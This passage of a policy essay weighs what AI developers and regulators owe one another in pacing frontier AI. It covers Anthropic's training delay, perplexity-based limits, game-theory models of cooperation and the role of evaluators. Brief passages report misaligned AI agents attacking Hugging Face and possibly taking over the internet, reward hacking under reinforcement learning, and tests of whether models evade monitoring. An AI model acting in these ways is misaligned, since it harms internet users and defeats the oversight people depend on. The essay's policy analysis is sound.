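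Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran similar rules through the AI Futures Project's model. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

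| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The 14-day wait does more than the six-week postponement because it repeats with each new model and slows the research itself. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei (2026) argued in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not add nearly that much time.

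The estimate of two to three days doesn't account for how well Anthropic might use the time. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If this work stopped a thief from copying the next model, it could matter far more than the three days themselves.

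The estimate also leaves out how other developers would react. They might use the six weeks to catch up, or copy Anthropic and slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies depend on American progress, because they train on the output of American models and buy the same datasets more cheaply a few months later. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. A slowdown across the American industry would therefore slow them as well, but if Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google continue, Chinese companies still have plenty of new models to learn from.

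### What kind of act was the delay?

If Anthropic owed only some helpful act, improving security before training a more powerful model would seem to qualify. But a duty to contribute can be demanding, like the obligations of conduct that require a state to use all the means at its disposal. By that standard, a six-week delay is not obviously enough. Anthropic doesn't treat six weeks as fixed, since Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

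Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has done even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned it in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader called Archimedes raised the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed the time for later stages of training anyway. In that case it would have given up very little.

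The delay makes more sense as a signal. Under Björnsson's principle of Signal Willingness, people can show they are ready to contribute by making a modest first contribution, which need not achieve much by itself. It must be visible, and it is more convincing if it involves a sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors were untroubled, but some funds had to buy shares because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes.

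Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI had also slowed down, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety. OpenAI says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that without shared standards a company that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. It is as if Alice and Bertha had each given up the solvent for a few weeks, at different times, without being able to see each other's boats.

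It is also unclear exactly what Anthropic is signalling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but this would not count against a pause that included them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined, and suspects that he would not. If Amodei said yes, he would be making the kind of declaration that Albertzart thinks people owe one another, that they are ready to act if the others will.

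Such declarations achieve nothing if everyone waits for the others to act first. Tech Trenches criticized an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down for this reason, since it applied only if every rival did the same. The new delay avoids this problem because Anthropic acted without waiting for others.

If AI developers and governments share a duty to make AI safe, Anthropic's delay is at most a small part of what they owe together. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If the shared duty goes unfulfilled, Anthropic is harder to excuse than Alice is when only she stops polluting, because she gave up the solvent and Anthropic is still building more powerful models, though it has postponed one of them.

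### Why signals might help

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, analyses responsible AI development as a collective action problem. Safety work takes time and money, so a careful company may lose to a careless one, even if every company would prefer all of them to be careful. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another to do so, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less if they cooperate and a rival doesn't, gain less from exploiting a careful rival, and suffer more when nobody cooperates.

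An example shows why the fourth condition matters so much. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each be careful or rush. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each gets 1 instead of 3. Even if A announces that it is ready to be careful, B will still prefer to rush.

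Now suppose that customers or regulators punish a company that rushes past a careful rival, so that it gets 2 instead of 4. A careful company can now safely announce its plans, because if B expects A to be careful, B's best choice is to be careful too. If B expects A to rush, B will still rush, since 1 is better than 0. The outcome then depends on what each company expects of the other, and a believable signal can change it.

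Amodei thinks that market pressure already works in this way. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors adopt it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies usually take much more interest in the practice. This could work well for publishing safety research, but it seems less likely to work for slowing down, because a company that slows down gives up a lead that its competitors want.

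### Agreeing on a limit

To slow down together, the companies need to agree on what each must do. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a company could exceed one only after showing it had adequate safeguards.

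OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already argued that developers should compare models by their perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text after pretraining (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Researchers often express the same thing as pretraining loss. OpenAI published its own figures, although they help competitors see where it stands.

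Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself. After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems but leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's older models. The last column is a capabilities index that Anthropic uses.

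| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

An agreement not to train models below a loss of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was much more capable. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake.

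Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text less well, and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be good, though less good than some alternatives. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies.

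This technical argument matters for what the companies owe, because they cannot each do their part to stay below a limit without knowing where it is, or tell whether a rival has exceeded it without a way to measure the rival's models. Exchanging loss curves is therefore a step towards being able to slow down together, even if loss turns out to be the wrong measure. But OpenAI's proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check that companies respect it, or set a penalty for those that don't.

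More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked for this sort of preparation in an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories were in effect acting on what Collins calls a duty to collectivise.

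Governments have begun to take similar steps. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for his proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a summit in November of that year.

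That could be too late. In September Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, as badly aligned as those that had attacked Hugging Face but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. Even the end of that period falls two months before the summit. The United States, the most important country for an agreement, also may not want one. In September President Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

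### Does a developer owe only its own safeguards?

On one view, Anthropic has no duty concerning its rivals' models, because it cannot control them and "ought" implies "can". It should secure and test its own models and hold back any that are dangerous, but OpenAI or a Chinese company is responsible for what it does with its own.

Anthropic's own plans distinguish what the company will do alone from what requires others to act. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps and committed the company only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The second step requires coordination within democratic countries, and the third requires it worldwide. The first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, was published in 2023 and committed Anthropic to pausing training if its safety measures fell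 behind its models' abilities. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do.

However, a developer can do more about its rivals than this view implies. It cannot make them careful, but it does not need their consent to tell them what it is prepared to do, share its safety research or support laws that would bind everyone. So the principle that "ought" implies "can" rules out a duty to make the industry safe, but not a duty to work towards agreement and regulation. Amodei seems to accept such a duty, since his second essay is largely an outline for legislation.

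A leading company that helps to write its own rules might well favour ones that suit leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should police itself. Lawmakers therefore have reason to treat Anthropic's proposals with suspicion, and perhaps Anthropic has reason to support rules that would burden it more than its competitors. But this conflict of interest doesn't justify the company staying silent about dangers it knows more about than lawmakers do.

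The harder question is whether a developer should stop even if its rivals continue. RogerDearnaley, another reader of the LessWrong post, defends Anthropic's refusal with rough numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Leaving the work to somebody else would then be a bad bet for Anthropic.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic will get there first if it stays in, and that its presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that it gets there first, and let *d* be the amount by which its taking part lowers the chance of a good result, for example by making everyone hurry. The chance of a good result is 0.6 + 0.2*q* − *d* if Anthropic continues and 0.6 if it stops. Continuing is therefore better only if *d* is less than 0.2*q*, which is ten percentage points if Anthropic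 has an even chance of getting there first. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, though he thinks the race to the top makes up for it.

Every developer can also make this calculation with itself as the careful one. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each believe the world is safest with them in front, all three will continue, and at least two will be wrong. This should make Anthropic less confident in its 80%, though it doesn't show that the company is wrong.

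The calculation also depends on where the danger comes from. If it depends only on who first builds an extremely powerful system, a developer that drops out only changes who wins. But every such system may add to the danger. Suppose three companies each build one, and each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.9³, or about 73%. If one company stops, it rises to 81%. If the danger does add up in this way, one developer's restraint does a lot of good even when its rivals carry on, and Anthropic could not defend continuing by saying that somebody else will build the technology anyway.

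Torpman would go further and say that Anthropic has a reason to stop even if stopping makes no difference. But other considerations can outweigh that reason, and would if Dearnaley's numbers were right and a less careful company took Anthropic's place.

Restraint can be temporary. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This plan is more for a country than a company, but a company could take a similar approach to its competitors. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that a leading company can delay somewhat without losing its lead, at least if its closest competitors also slow down.

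This uncertainty does not apply to a developer's own models, because a company can avoid causing a catastrophe with a model by not building it, whatever its rivals do. So if Anthropic could not make a very powerful model acceptably safe, it would have to do without one. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if it were not. Without an answer to the second question, the promise gives little assurance, because a company that makes money from its models has a strong motive not to notice that it cannot make them safe.

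### What only a regulator can supply

Outside evaluators could help to notice when AI development speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recently sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors to speed up. That may be true, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission, which the company can withdraw.

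A regulator can give evaluators a legal right to be present at AI companies. It can see confidential figures that the companies would not show each other, and tell each company whether the others are keeping to an agreement. It can also make such an agreement possible. Amodei notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and requires government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. A regulator can also stop a company from training or releasing a model, whereas a developer can only stop itself. Amodei's proposed legislation would give the government that power.

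Regulators therefore owe a rule that binds even the least careful company, which developers cannot provide however well they behave. Regulators can act before they are sure of the danger. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the American government should now take steps that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated, so that it has the option of slowing AI down later. This resembles Aas's duty to be prepared, except that a government may need years to get ready. The regulator's duty is still mostly a duty to contribute, because a regulator cannot guarantee that no company will ever deceive it.

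If a developer fails to do its part, the regulator has to act first, because other developers cannot make up for the failure by being more careful with their own models. Those developers can report what they know and refuse to relax their own standards in response. Employees and embedded evaluators may be the only people who know about the failure, so they have a duty to warn the regulator, and the regulator needs to give them a safe way to do so.

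If the regulator fails to do its part, developers have more to do. Before any law requires it, Anthropic can admit evaluators, publish its incidents and observe a waiting period. These steps replace some of what a regulator would do at Anthropic, but they don't constrain a company that refuses to take them. Only another public authority can come closer to doing that. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants any federal law to leave American states free to set stricter rules in most areas, which would allow them to act if the federal government did not. Other countries can help too. Britain has offered AI companies independent evaluation by its AI Security Institute, whose annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. The European Union can take a dangerous model off its own market, much as foreign authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. But neither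 can stop an American company from training such a model and using it in the United States.
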